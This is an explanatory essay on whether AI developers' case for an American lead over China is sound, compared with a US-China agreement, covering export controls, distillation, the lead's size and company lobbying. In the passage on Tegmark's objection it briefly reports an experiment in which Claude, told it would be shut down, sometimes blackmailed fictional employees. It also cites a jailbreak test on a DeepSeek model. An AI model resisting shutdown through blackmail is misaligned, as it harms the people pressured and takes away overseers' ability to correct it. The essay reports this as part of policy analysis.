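# AI developers' case for a democratic lead over China, and the alternative of a US-China agreement

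## The dispute and its terms

Dario Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models. In the autumn of 2026 he argued publicly that AI companies should slow down, because their systems could outrun anyone's ability to understand and control them. He also argued that authoritarian states, of which China has by far the most advanced AI, must not build such systems first. These positions are in tension, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, stated both in one paragraph. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", then said that the industry still has to slow down.

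A country can slow down and still stay ahead in two ways. It can build a bigger lead first, measured by how many months its best models are ahead of its rival's, or it can reach an agreement under which its rival slows down too. Amodei wants the United States to do some of each, by coordinating with China on safety while still refusing to sell it advanced chips. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, interviewed by the Associated Press for ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), wondered what that cooperation would look like from Beijing.

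The dominance argument is the claim that democracies must gain and keep a clear lead over authoritarian states in AI. Amodei's version is the entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies secures the lead and offers benefits to states that join. People who favour a US-China agreement may accept some of this, which is one reason the dispute is hard to follow.

### The companies and the governments

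The main American companies are Anthropic, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Google DeepMind (which makes Gemini). All three build frontier models, the most capable of their day, and compete with one another as well as with China. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman publicly agreed, as did Elon Musk (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

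President Donald Trump was much less enthusiastic. He accepted that AI needs some regulation but gave no specifics, and said of the American lead, "I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins." Eleven days later, Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments had just held talks on AI. Trump's statements to reporters are therefore an unreliable guide to what his officials are doing.

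President Xi Jinping's government presents itself as the side that wants global rules. Its foreign ministry responded to Amodei's September essay by saying that everyone should work together on AI and that "fearmongering" would only disrupt the effort. Chinese developers of AI models include DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance, and Huawei makes AI chips. It is uncertain how far they are behind their American competitors. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) put the best American systems "at least several months" ahead. The Associated Press reported in September that Chinese models are often cheaper and, by some measures, just as capable.

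### Compute, export controls and distillation

Compute is computing power, which in AI comes mainly from specialised chips in large data centres. Developers need it both to train models and to run them for customers. According to Anthropic, most of the gains in AI capability have historically come from using more compute. Testing new training methods also takes compute, so a company with more chips can try more methods, and the methods that work get more out of every chip. This is how Anthropic expects an advantage in compute to grow into a lasting lead in AI.

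Compute is central to the argument over China because governments can withhold it. Researchers change jobs and ideas spread through published papers, but the best AI chips come from a few companies in the United States and allied countries. Chhabra (2025), testifying for Anthropic at a Senate hearing, called access to these chips and the tools for making them the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up.

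Export controls are the legal limits that the United States and its allies place on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The last three American administrations have all supported them. Anthropic cites an analysis of the two companies' plans in which Huawei produces 4% of the total computing power that the American chipmaker Nvidia produces in 2026, and 2% in 2027. (Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies that the controls hold back, so it has an interest in how people judge them.)

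The controls do not fully block China's access to advanced American chips. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server company Supermicro and two other people with diverting to China $2.5 billion worth of servers containing these chips. Chinese companies have also rented chips they could not buy. The *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. When Anthropic described this practice in May 2026, the law restricted chip sales but not remote use. Stan (2026) reported in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked Washington in September to act against both smuggling and remote access.

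Distillation is a way of catching up with fewer chips. A developer puts many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. The weaker model picks up some of the stronger one's abilities, and its developer skips much of the research that produced them. The developer still needs chips, because distilling well takes a fair amount of compute. The dispute is over companies that distil a competitor's model against the competitor's wishes. Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models, and the FBI and two other US security agencies made a similar accusation in a September 2026 advisory. China's commerce ministry called the American claims groundless, said that many AI companies use distillation, and accused the United States of seeking a monopoly.

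### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do a growing share of building their successors. A model that writes code and runs experiments helps developers build the next model faster, and that model is better at both. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, which was starting across the industry.

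He gave this as a reason to slow down, but it also strengthens the case for staying ahead. If the best models build the next ones, whoever is in front when the process takes hold may pull away, and a delay of a few months could grow into a much longer gap. Anthropic made roughly this point in May, when it argued that this accelerating feedback loop would turn an advantage in compute into a durable lead. Two people can therefore agree about how fast AI is moving and still disagree about whether to hurry, depending largely on whether they fear losing control of the systems more than they fear a Chinese lead.

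### Track I and Track II talks

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, defines Track I as direct communication between governments, through heads of state, diplomats and other officials. Track II talks are unofficial meetings of experts, scientists or company staff, without direct government involvement. In Track 1.5 talks, officials meet with outsiders in a less formal setting. Beijing hosted a China-US Track 1.5 meeting in August 2026, with AI on the agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

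Track II talks are useful partly because they can't bind a government, which only Track I talks can do. The Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. R. David Edelman, who takes part in it, explained in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that the participants can explore where the two countries' policies might overlap while the governments keep "total deniability". Officials can later take up an idea or leave it alone. Unofficial talks sometimes lead to formal agreements, and NTI gives the example of the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization.

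Official talks on AI have been much rarer. The two governments held one round in May 2024 and then did not formally discuss AI risks for two years, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter article. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to resume the talks. Someone who says that Americans and Chinese "are talking about AI safety" may mean official or Track II talks. A statement by scientists at a Track II meeting shows only that some people in both countries think a measure is workable.

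### The escape condition

The last term comes from criminal law. Courts sometimes excuse a person who did harm under pressure, but only if that person had no reasonable and safe way out, a requirement called the escape condition.

Suppose a man tells a shop assistant on Monday that he will stab her unless she leaves the stockroom unlocked on Friday night. She believes him and leaves it unlocked, and he empties it. If she could safely have gone to the police during the week, her excuse that she was threatened fails, however frightened she was. If he makes the same threat at the counter with the knife in his hand, the excuse probably succeeds. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Defences* (2018), guidance for prosecutors in England, includes a real case in which the defendant could have gone to the police at any time over two and a half years, and the trial judge did not let the jury consider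 the excuse.

The test is partly objective. In *R. v. Ryan*, a judgment of the Supreme Court of Canada, LeBel and Cromwell (2013) wrote that the accused must have had "no safe avenue of escape", and that courts judge this by what a reasonable person in a similar situation would have seen. The assistant's own conviction that she was trapped is not enough, but a way out that would probably have got her stabbed doesn't count against her. The law also requires, among other things, that the harm done be no greater than the harm avoided.

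The pressure on AI companies to work fast comes from their situation. China has not threatened Anthropic to make it work faster, and nobody is prosecuting an AI company for haste. English law has very similar rules for pressure from circumstances and pressure from threats. Under an old definition quoted in the prosecutors' guidance, a person pleading necessity must have acted "only to avoid consequences which could not otherwise be avoided". Most people apply a similar test outside the courts when a friend or colleague says "I had no choice".

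AI developers make a similar argument about their rivals. Amodei wrote that building AI too fast is reckless, but that not building it either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". Anthropic's May paper warned that with Chinese labs close behind, companies in both countries would feel more pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments might hesitate to require them. Catherine Thorbecke, in a September 2026 column that Jewish World Review carried, hoped that official talks could keep mutual suspicion from becoming "an excuse for reckless acceleration".

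If the pressure to hurry comes from China, an agreement in which both countries slow down would relieve it without requiring either to fall behind. Such an agreement is therefore one possible way out in the sense of the escape condition. Alternatively, a company could slow down alone, or American companies could slow down together under a law that binds them all. An agreement with China would not relieve all of the pressure, because some of it comes from commercial competition at home, as Amodei himself says. Unlike the shop assistant, AI companies also have some influence over whether this way out exists, because they advise and lobby the government that would have to negotiate the agreement.

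### Three positions on leading and negotiating

People who say "America must stay ahead" can hold quite different views about talking to Beijing, though both critics and supporters tend to treat these views as one. The views differ mostly over what the Chinese government would do.

One position is that the United States should **lead and never negotiate**, because Beijing will break or exploit whatever it signs. Force Distance Times (2024) based its argument on a 2006 technology agreement that put an American reactor, the Westinghouse AP1000, at the centre of China's nuclear energy programme. Over the next decade, entities tied to the Chinese government stole Westinghouse's designs and data, and by 2020 China had a state-owned competitor. Force Distance Times concluded that the United States should lead, work with worthwhile partners and punish untrustworthy ones. The episode is good evidence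 about sharing technology but weaker evidence about an agreement on mutual restraint, which need not involve handing over any designs (though checking compliance might expose some secrets). A related view opposes slowing down but does not address whether to negotiate. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agreed with Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins.

**Lead in order to negotiate.** On this view, an agreement is worth having, but Beijing will only make a real one if it is behind. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that an effective agreement is "unattainable" as long as China thinks it can catch up and does not fear reprisal for cheating. China would refuse limits on closing the gap, and if it did accept them, nobody could verify its compliance. The United States therefore has to change those conditions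 first. Anthropic's May paper roughly fits this position. It called a lead a "fundamental prerequisite" for favourable terms with authoritarian states and said that safety talks go best when the American advantage is large. The position leaves open how large a lead would be enough, which can make it hard to tell in practice from never negotiating.

Supporters of **negotiating now** argue that both countries already share the danger and neither has time to wait. In September 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell and 16 colleagues urged Trump to seek a formal agreement with Xi on guardrails and global standards for frontier AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*). They also asked him to consider a mutual pause in development (IANS, *US senators seek AI safety pact with China*, 2026). The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and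 China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) also argued for putting a slower pace on the agenda of that month's official dialogue.

People can support talks now without wanting to sell China chips or expecting much from the talks. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026), another American think tank, argued for renewed talks but rejected any trade of looser export controls for Chinese safety commitments. It also noted that China had begun to invest more in AI safety. A Shanghai laboratory had run its own tests for extreme risks, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark said the results were similar to his company's. In a second piece, in July, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommended "AI safety in parallel", with modest goals and continued competition. Some Chinese experts also favor limited cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called a sweeping cooperation framework "unrealistic"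 and proposed narrow exchanges on topics such as safety testing and reporting AI incidents.

A developer's choice among these positions affects what it can say about the escape condition. If it believes Beijing would never keep an agreement, it has to accept that this way out was never available. If it wants to lead first, it can say that the way out is not available yet, but then it matters a great deal whether pursuing a lead makes an agreement more or less likely. A developer that believes governments could reach an agreement now would need some other reason for its haste.

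## The argument that democracies must lead, and the objections to it

Amodei's case for a democratic lead depends on a prediction about what AI will soon be able to do. Someone who expects AI to remain an ordinary technology, however lucrative, has little reason to accept his case. He introduced the entente strategy in a few paragraphs of *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), a long and mostly hopeful essay. He gave fuller reasons in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay about risks. Anthropic added figures in its May 2026 paper, *2028*.

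The strategy combines a threat with an offer. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply of chips, develop AI quickly, and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would share AI's benefits with countries that support it. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, and eventually they would do better to give up competing and take the same bargain. In the best case, the result would be an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed. Amodei described this as his current guess, and said it would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about the balance between threat and offer.

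### The argument step by step

Amodei doesn't list his premises, but the three texts together make roughly this argument:

1. Powerful AI will give whoever controls it decisive military power, and will let a government repress its people far more thoroughly than any government can today.
2. A lead in AI may compound, because AI systems help build their successors.
3. Nobody can persuade the Chinese government to stop.
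4. Chips are the bottleneck.
5. Democracies should therefore deny China chips and build a lead.
6. They can then spend part of that lead on developing AI more carefully.

Amodei defines powerful AI as systems that are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can run as millions of copies at once. He asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million such geniuses in a data centre, taking ten actions for every one that people can take. He compares a state without anything similar to mice fighting a war against humans. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders at home, and AI-run drones and surveillance systems would remove the risk that those people refuse. Amodei also doubts that nuclear weapons would protect a country that fell behind, since powerful AI might find its submarines or attack the satellites that detect launches. He concedes that AI may never be able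 to do this, but thinks the stakes are too high to rely on that.

A compounding lead can mean that each month of the lead becomes worth more, or that the lead gets longer. If each generation of AI halves the time it takes to build the next, the leading country might reach successive generations in months 0, 12, 18, 21 and 22.5, with a rival following the same path six months later. In month 13 the leader is one generation ahead, and in month 23 it is three generations ahead, although the rival still trails by six months. Self-improvement alone therefore makes each month of a lead worth more, but to make the lead longer, the leader also needs an advantage that its rival can't copy. Anthropic thinks compute is that advantage, and in its favourable scenario for 2028 the American lead is still growing.

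The claim that China will not stop has the least support of the six. Amodei gave two reasons for it in January, that AI has enormous economic and military value and that nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt. If every company in the democracies stopped, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". But we can't infer from either reason how Chinese leaders would respond to a serious offer, and negotiators could work on the lack of enforcement.

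Amodei is sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, but he thinks that global restraint on biological weapons might be possible because "Even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks." This exception fits awkwardly with his scepticism, since dictatorships presumably don't want AI systems that they cannot control either. The cases do differ, because a dictator has very little to gain from a plague but a great deal to gain from powerful AI if he can keep control of it. A reader commenting on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, asked whether evidence that Amodei has yet to obtain might cause China to stop. Amodei thinks that rules should become stricter if the evidence of danger becomes stronger, so it is unclear why he expects Beijing's view to stay fixed.

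He thinks China is several years behind the United States in producing advanced chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building powerful AI will probably fall within those years, so export controls only have to work for a while. Critics usually object that the controls will push China into making its own chips. He answers that China is determined to do so anyway, and that selling it chips would only help it in the meantime.

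Anthropic's figures support him. The company puts Huawei's output at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026, based on both chipmakers' current production plans. It also cites a study in which the United States would have roughly 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but that figure assumes that Washington tightens its controls.

A Chinese developer with far less compute might still keep up by using it more efficiently. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported in September that this was happening. US agencies attributed the progress to distillation, but analysts thought it was only part of the explanation. Anthropic replies that finding efficient methods also takes compute, and that Chinese companies have stayed close by obtaining American chips and copying American models.

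Events in November 2026 have begun to test this. The US Commerce Department introduced a new rule while American companies clamped down on distillation, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* described Chinese developers as under pressure from both. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is good evidence that chips matter about as much as Amodei thinks, but weaker evidence that the controls will hold, because distillation could still undercut them, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) pointed out the same month.

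### How large the American lead is

Anthropic wrote in May that it "may be possible to lock in a 12-24 month lead" if the United States and its allies act. In that scenario, if American companies released a major new model in 2028, China would have nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Anthropic described the lead at the time as "at least several months", though people sometimes quote the 12-24 month figure as if it described the present.

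Independent estimates roughly agree with the lower figure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many tests into a single index of AI capability, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind.

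The gap in hacking skills has been shrinking. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, quoted results in his newsletter *Import AI 465* from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed American models released four to seven months before them. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

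Then in July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, which produces what users see on a screen. It also ranked above Anthropic's previous flagship model in a broader comparison of text answers, while costing 40% less. Within a week, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave a quite different account of the model's abilities.

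The two institutes tested Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, models tried to write working attacks on 41 real flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The top American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. These results were preliminary and covered only hacking, and the institutes did not use them to estimate how many months Kimi K3 was behind.

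Both sets of results can be right, because a model may write attractive web pages and still fail at long, difficult tasks. The long tasks matter more to Amodei's argument because they are closer to what an army or a self-improving AI system would need.

The size of the gap between American and Chinese models also depends on how it is measured. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) reported Stanford University's finding that only 2.7% separated the top American and Chinese models. But a difference in scores is a poor guide to how many months apart the models are, especially when the best models all do well on a test. Estimating the gap in months also takes some judgement, because developers release models at irregular intervals and no two models score exactly the same. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 preferred to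 fit a smooth trend to each country's models and compare the trends.

CAISI's comparison over time uses publicly released models. If American companies keep stronger models unreleased for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lead is larger than these estimates. Recursive self-improvement depends on the unreleased models, because developers use them to build the next generation.

The most recent forecast, from late November, is that the gap could be up to nine months (Ahmed 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). The United States seems to lead by seven or eight months overall and by less on some tasks, and the lead may be growing. This is well short of 12 months and closer to Anthropic's unfavourable scenario for 2028, in which Chinese models are "only a few months behind".

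### The buffer

Amodei wants a longer lead partly because it would let democracies slow down. He wrote in January that denying chips to autocracies would give democratic countries a buffer they could "spend" on building powerful AI more carefully, while still going fast enough to win comfortably. He called the result "a slight moderation" in the pace of development.

The buffer is the lead minus a reserve, the part of the lead a country insists on keeping. A country that is 18 months ahead and wants to stay at least six months ahead can give up 12 months of its lead for safety. It could stop development for a year or work at half speed for two years, and its rival would gain 12 months either way. With a lead of eight months and the same reserve, it could give up only two. Amodei does not say how large the reserve should be, and with a lead as short as the present one, the size of the buffer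 depends almost entirely on that choice.

Slowing China would widen the American lead and let the United States pause for longer. If chip controls cut China's pace to half of America's, the lead would grow by half a month every month, and the United States could pause for four months while losing only two months of its lead. But extending the lead from eight months to 18 would take 20 months, with American companies going at full speed the whole time. Amodei thought in January 2026 that powerful AI might be only one or two years away, so on his own forecast the United States might not reach an 18-month lead until after the period when it most needed to pause.

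A single company can pause for less time than its country can before a rival catches up. In a hypothetical race, the leading American company is three months ahead of the second, five months ahead of the third and 18 months ahead of China. If the leader stops alone, the second company catches up after three months, and the country hasn't slowed down much because the second company never stopped. If the first two agree to stop together, the third catches up with the leader after five months. The companies can use the full 12 months only if all three hold back, by agreement or because the law requires it.

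Amodei recognises this and wants a common legal framework for the race between companies in democracies, built from industry standards and regulation. But the example also shows that the Chinese threat explains little of a company's haste. The leading company in the example has a 15-month lead over China but doesn't dare to use it because of a competitor in the same country, and a longer lead over China would not change that.

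### Whether the same months can also buy an agreement

Anthropic also wants the lead for diplomatic reasons. It expects a large advantage to make safety talks more productive and to give the United States leverage over China on AI governance and trade.

Those months may already be gone by the time the talks begin. A country that starts 18 months ahead and uses 12 of them for safety work negotiates with a lead of only six, which is smaller than the lead the United States has now. If the talks come first, it can offer to slow down on condition that China does the same. If both countries then slow down by 12 months, each gets an extra year for safety work and the United States is still 18 months ahead. An agreement therefore makes time for safety work with far less loss of the lead than slowing down alone, and the lead is most useful in bargaining before any of it has been used.

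Negotiating with China would take time, and companies would keep building more dangerous systems during the talks. If the leading country refuses to slow down until Beijing signs an agreement, its lead doesn't make it any safer in the meantime, and might never do so if the talks fail late.

Amodei's best answer is probably that bargaining power comes from chips as well as models. A country that delays its next model for a year still owns its data centres and can start again. If the United States really had 11 times China's compute, it could let its lead shrink to six months and still have a credible way to rebuild it. But Beijing would have to believe that the United States would rebuild it, and a government that slowed down because it thought the technology was dangerous might not be very convincing.

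### Tegmark's objection: nobody wins if the winner loses control

Max Tegmark, who leads an AI safety research group at MIT, called the entente strategy a delusion in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He thinks the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people, is a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either crosses the finish line. In an arms race, by contrast, the winner ends up better off than the loser. He reasons that researchers are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. If the West pursues the entente strategy, he argues, China will too, and both will take risks with safety to build AGI first.

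Tegmark's alternative starts with national rules rather than a treaty. He wants each country to allow AI tools that meet its safety standards and to forbid AGI until someone can show that it is controllable. The standards would be numerical, as they are for jet engines, where regulators accept a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. He expects the US and China to adopt such rules out of self-interest, then work together to impose them on everyone else. Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024) quoted him as saying that no government, including China's, has an incentive to build something that takes away all its power.

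Amodei accepts part of this. He says that AI systems are unpredictable and difficult to control, and he describes an experiment in which Claude, told that it was about to be shut down, sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who could do it. But he rejects the claim that theory alone can show disaster to be inevitable, or even probable. He thinks that better training and methods for examining what happens inside a model can reduce the risk given time, which the buffer is supposed to provide.

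An example with invented numbers shows where the two of them disagree. Suppose losing control of AI scores 0, a Chinese lead with AI under control scores 20, both countries holding back scores 90, and a democratic lead with AI under control scores 100. Suppose also that racing carries a 30% chance of losing control, whichever country does it, and that the United States wins if it races. Racing is then worth an average of 70 points. Holding back is worth 90 if China also holds back, but an average of only 14 if China races alone. Holding back is therefore the better choice only if the chance that China also holds back is above about 74%.

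If the chance of losing control rises to 80%, racing is worth 20 points, and holding back is better as long as the chance of Chinese restraint is above about 19%. As the chance of losing control approaches 100%, even a small chance of Chinese restraint is enough to make holding back better. A government that believed Tegmark completely would stop without needing an agreement.

Agreements matter in the many cases where leaders think that AI might escape their control but might also give them world dominance. In these cases Tegmark's appeal to self-interest is weaker than he suggests, because a leader may prefer to risk losing control of AI rather than live under a rival who has AI. Such a leader could also impose strict standards on consumer products while secretly continuing a military programme.

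Tegmark has a good answer to people who fear permanent dictatorship more than loss of control. A dictator can use powerful AI to rule forever only if the AI obeys him. The more likely it is that nobody can control such systems, the less reason Americans have to fear an early Chinese success more than an early American one, because Beijing would lose power along with everyone else.

The numbers also don't include Amodei's proposal, which is to take the lead and then use it to slow down. If this cut the chance of losing control from 30% to 10%, it would be worth 90 points, the same as mutual restraint. This is the strongest reply to Tegmark, but it requires a lead much longer than two months. It also assumes that companies would slow down once they were ahead, and Amodei complained in January that American policymakers had mostly rejected even the modest rules Anthropic supported.

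### Whether democracies can be trusted with the power

AI lets a handful of people do what used to require thousands of willing soldiers and officials. Amodei uses this to explain why autocracy would become so much worse, but he acknowledges that it applies to elected governments too. Democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armies and intelligence services on their own citizens, and he warns that AI could circumvent these safeguards, some of which are already eroding. He ranks democracies with advanced AI second among the actors that worry him most, after the Chinese Communist Party.

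Current Affairs, an American political magazine, put the objection more bluntly, accusing him of a "shockingly simplistic view" that divides the world into good democracies and bad autocracies. It argued that the actual beneficiary would be the American military under Trump, whose government had just invaded another country.

Amodei replies that democracies should use AI for national defence "in all ways except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He would rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda, and would support new civil liberties laws and perhaps a constitutional amendment. He worries in particular about drone armies with too few "fingers on the button", which a few people could use without anyone else's cooperation. He also wants an international taboo against the worst uses of AI, and wants them treated as crimes against humanity.

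These are reasonable limits, but most of them don't exist yet. The coalition would acquire the power first and then have to accept restrictions on it, when it had less reason than ever to fear anyone. Amodei can still argue that voters, courts and a free press make abuse less likely in the United States than in China, where citizens have no say, and I don't think the objection convincingly refutes that. His argument is a reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but a much weaker reason to prefer overwhelming American superiority to an agreement that limits both countries.

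### Risks that a coalition cannot keep out

Some AI dangers would reach democracies no matter which country led. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. If that continues, a dangerous capability that first appears in a closely guarded American model will be available for anyone to download a few months later. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 with open weights, and UK AISI and CAISI found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

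Anthropic answers that even a short lead gives defenders time to prepare. In April 2026 it gave selected partners early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in a month than they had fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic argued that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

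This works better for software than for disease. Amodei expects little from defences against biological attack, because a pathogen spreads by itself while vaccines and protective equipment have to reach huge numbers of people. He therefore accepts that protection against bioweapons may require working with adversaries.

Loss of control is an even harder problem for the entente strategy. Anthropic reported that only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of last year. It also cited a CAISI test in which, under a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. Anthropic uses these figures to argue that democracies should lead, but they are also a reason to want an agreement soon, since an American lead does not make Chinese models safer. The coalition also could not count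 on its own AI to contain one that had escaped, because, as Amodei warns, good AI systems may not always be able to defend against bad ones.

### The commercial interest behind the argument

Anthropic's commercial interest in this argument goes beyond holding back its Chinese competitors, because it makes money by building the technology that it says democracies must build first. Tegmark noted that "scaling quickly" is part of the entente strategy, and compared the AI companies' arguments to those that tobacco and oil companies have used against regulation.

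The comparison with tobacco companies is only partly fair. They denied that their product was dangerous, while Amodei publicises the dangers of AI and asks for laws that would bind Anthropic. He says that Anthropic's filters against bioweapons requests account for close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. He also names AI companies as a danger, because they could use their products to manipulate their customers. Companies that want to sell chips to China also have a commercial interest, but in the opposite conclusion.

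A developer's commercial interest is a stronger reason to doubt its claims when outsiders can't check them. Anthropic's estimate of the present American lead holds up well against independent tests. Nobody can run a similar test on the claim that China would never stop, or on Amodei's belief that if one company doesn't build powerful AI, others will do so nearly as fast. Both claims justify continuing to build powerful AI, so they need more evidence than he has given.

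### Whether a lead invites an attack

Chinese leaders can also read Amodei's essays, and the more convincing they find his argument for an American lead, the more reason they have to prevent one. If they believe that powerful AI brings decisive military superiority and that the leading country's advantage may soon become permanent, they might act before that happens by sabotaging American data centres or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips.

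Amodei touches on the problem in a footnote, where he says that disagreement about whether nuclear deterrence still works could destabilise nuclear conflict. He makes the problem worse elsewhere by calling for democracies to use their intelligence services "to disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", and by considering the view that people can no longer accept autocracy at all once powerful AI exists. An autocratic government could reasonably read this as a threat to its survival.

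Anthropic expects an overwhelming American advantage to deter aggression. That may be true once the advantage exists, but a rival would be most tempted to attack earlier, while it could still prevent that advantage. A better reply to this objection is that a close race is dangerous too, because each country would constantly worry that the other was about to pull far ahead. Amodei can also point to the entente strategy's promise to share AI's benefits with countries that stop competing. That promise would discourage an attack only if Beijing trusted it before the United States became strong enough to break it.

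## What AI companies have asked governments to do

American AI companies mostly agree that China is a threat, but they have asked for very different laws because of it. In the spring of 2025, OpenAI cited China in asking Washington to override state AI laws, Anthropic in asking for tighter limits on chip exports, and Microsoft in asking for looser ones. Some companies have since changed position, so a quotation from 2024 may not reflect what the same company wants now.

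### OpenAI

In June 2023 Altman told a Beijing conference by video link that China should play a key role in shaping AI guardrails, according to The Star's *OpenAI’s CEO calls on China to help shape AI safety guidelines* (2023). In *Who will control the future of AI?*, a July 2024 essay for *The Washington Post*, he called for an American-led coalition to beat authoritarian governments. He wrote that either the United States and its allies would shape AI or authoritarian states would, and added, "There is no third option". He expected authoritarian governments to build new cyberweapons and force foreign companies to hand over user data if they took the lead. In Axios' *Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race* (2024), he complained that Washington was not taking this seriously enough.

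Altman's essay made four requests: better protection against theft of models, many more data centres and power plants, clear rules on chip exports and foreign investment, and new international arrangements for setting norms. In the last request, he wrote that the United States would have to "engage with China and maintain an ongoing dialogue". He therefore ruled out a third option for who leads but still wanted talks. Ma's (2024) *Fortune* article, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*, summarised all four requests but left out the line about China.

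In March 2025 OpenAI also left out talks with China when it sent the White House proposals for the AI Action Plan, a national strategy that officials were then writing. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president of global affairs, warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. He took R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek had released in January, as a sign that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Most of his requests would have removed obstacles for American companies, but he also wanted to bar China and a few countries aligned with it from "democratic AI systems" altogether.

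Altman made the same case to the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May 2025, saying in *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025) that American-led AI must prevail over an authoritarian version and that the United States needed far more infrastructure. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* that he called proposals to make developers vet their systems before release "disastrous". Two years earlier he had asked lawmakers to regulate AI, as Axios noted in *AI leaders make their hands-off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025). He did not oppose all regulation, and agreed with one senator that it should depend on the level of risk.

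OpenAI continued to lobby in these terms in an October 2025 letter, which tied the American lead to chips, data, talent and energy (OpenAI, 2025). In February 2026 the company wrote to the House committee on China about "American-Led, Democratic AI", and Mahmood (2026) cited the letter in testimony.

In May 2026, hours before Trump met Xi in Beijing, Lehane said OpenAI would support a US-led global AI body that included China. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026), he compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards and counts China among its members. He thought governments might build it by linking CAISI to other countries' AI safety institutes, much as Altman had suggested in 2024. Lehane treated the American lead as leverage to use in negotiations now. It is unclear whether either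 government would have wanted such a body. White House officials had earlier indicated they would reject global governance of AI, and China might not join an organisation led by the United States.

### Anthropic

Anthropic has mostly cited the threat from China to ask for restrictions. It called the February 2025 AI Action Summit in Paris a missed opportunity and said that democracies must keep authoritarian countries from using AI to establish global military dominance. It asked governments to pay more attention to the chip supply chain and to make developers disclose how they carry out their safety plans. It wanted international meetings to spend more time on the dangers of AI, but did not propose talks with China.

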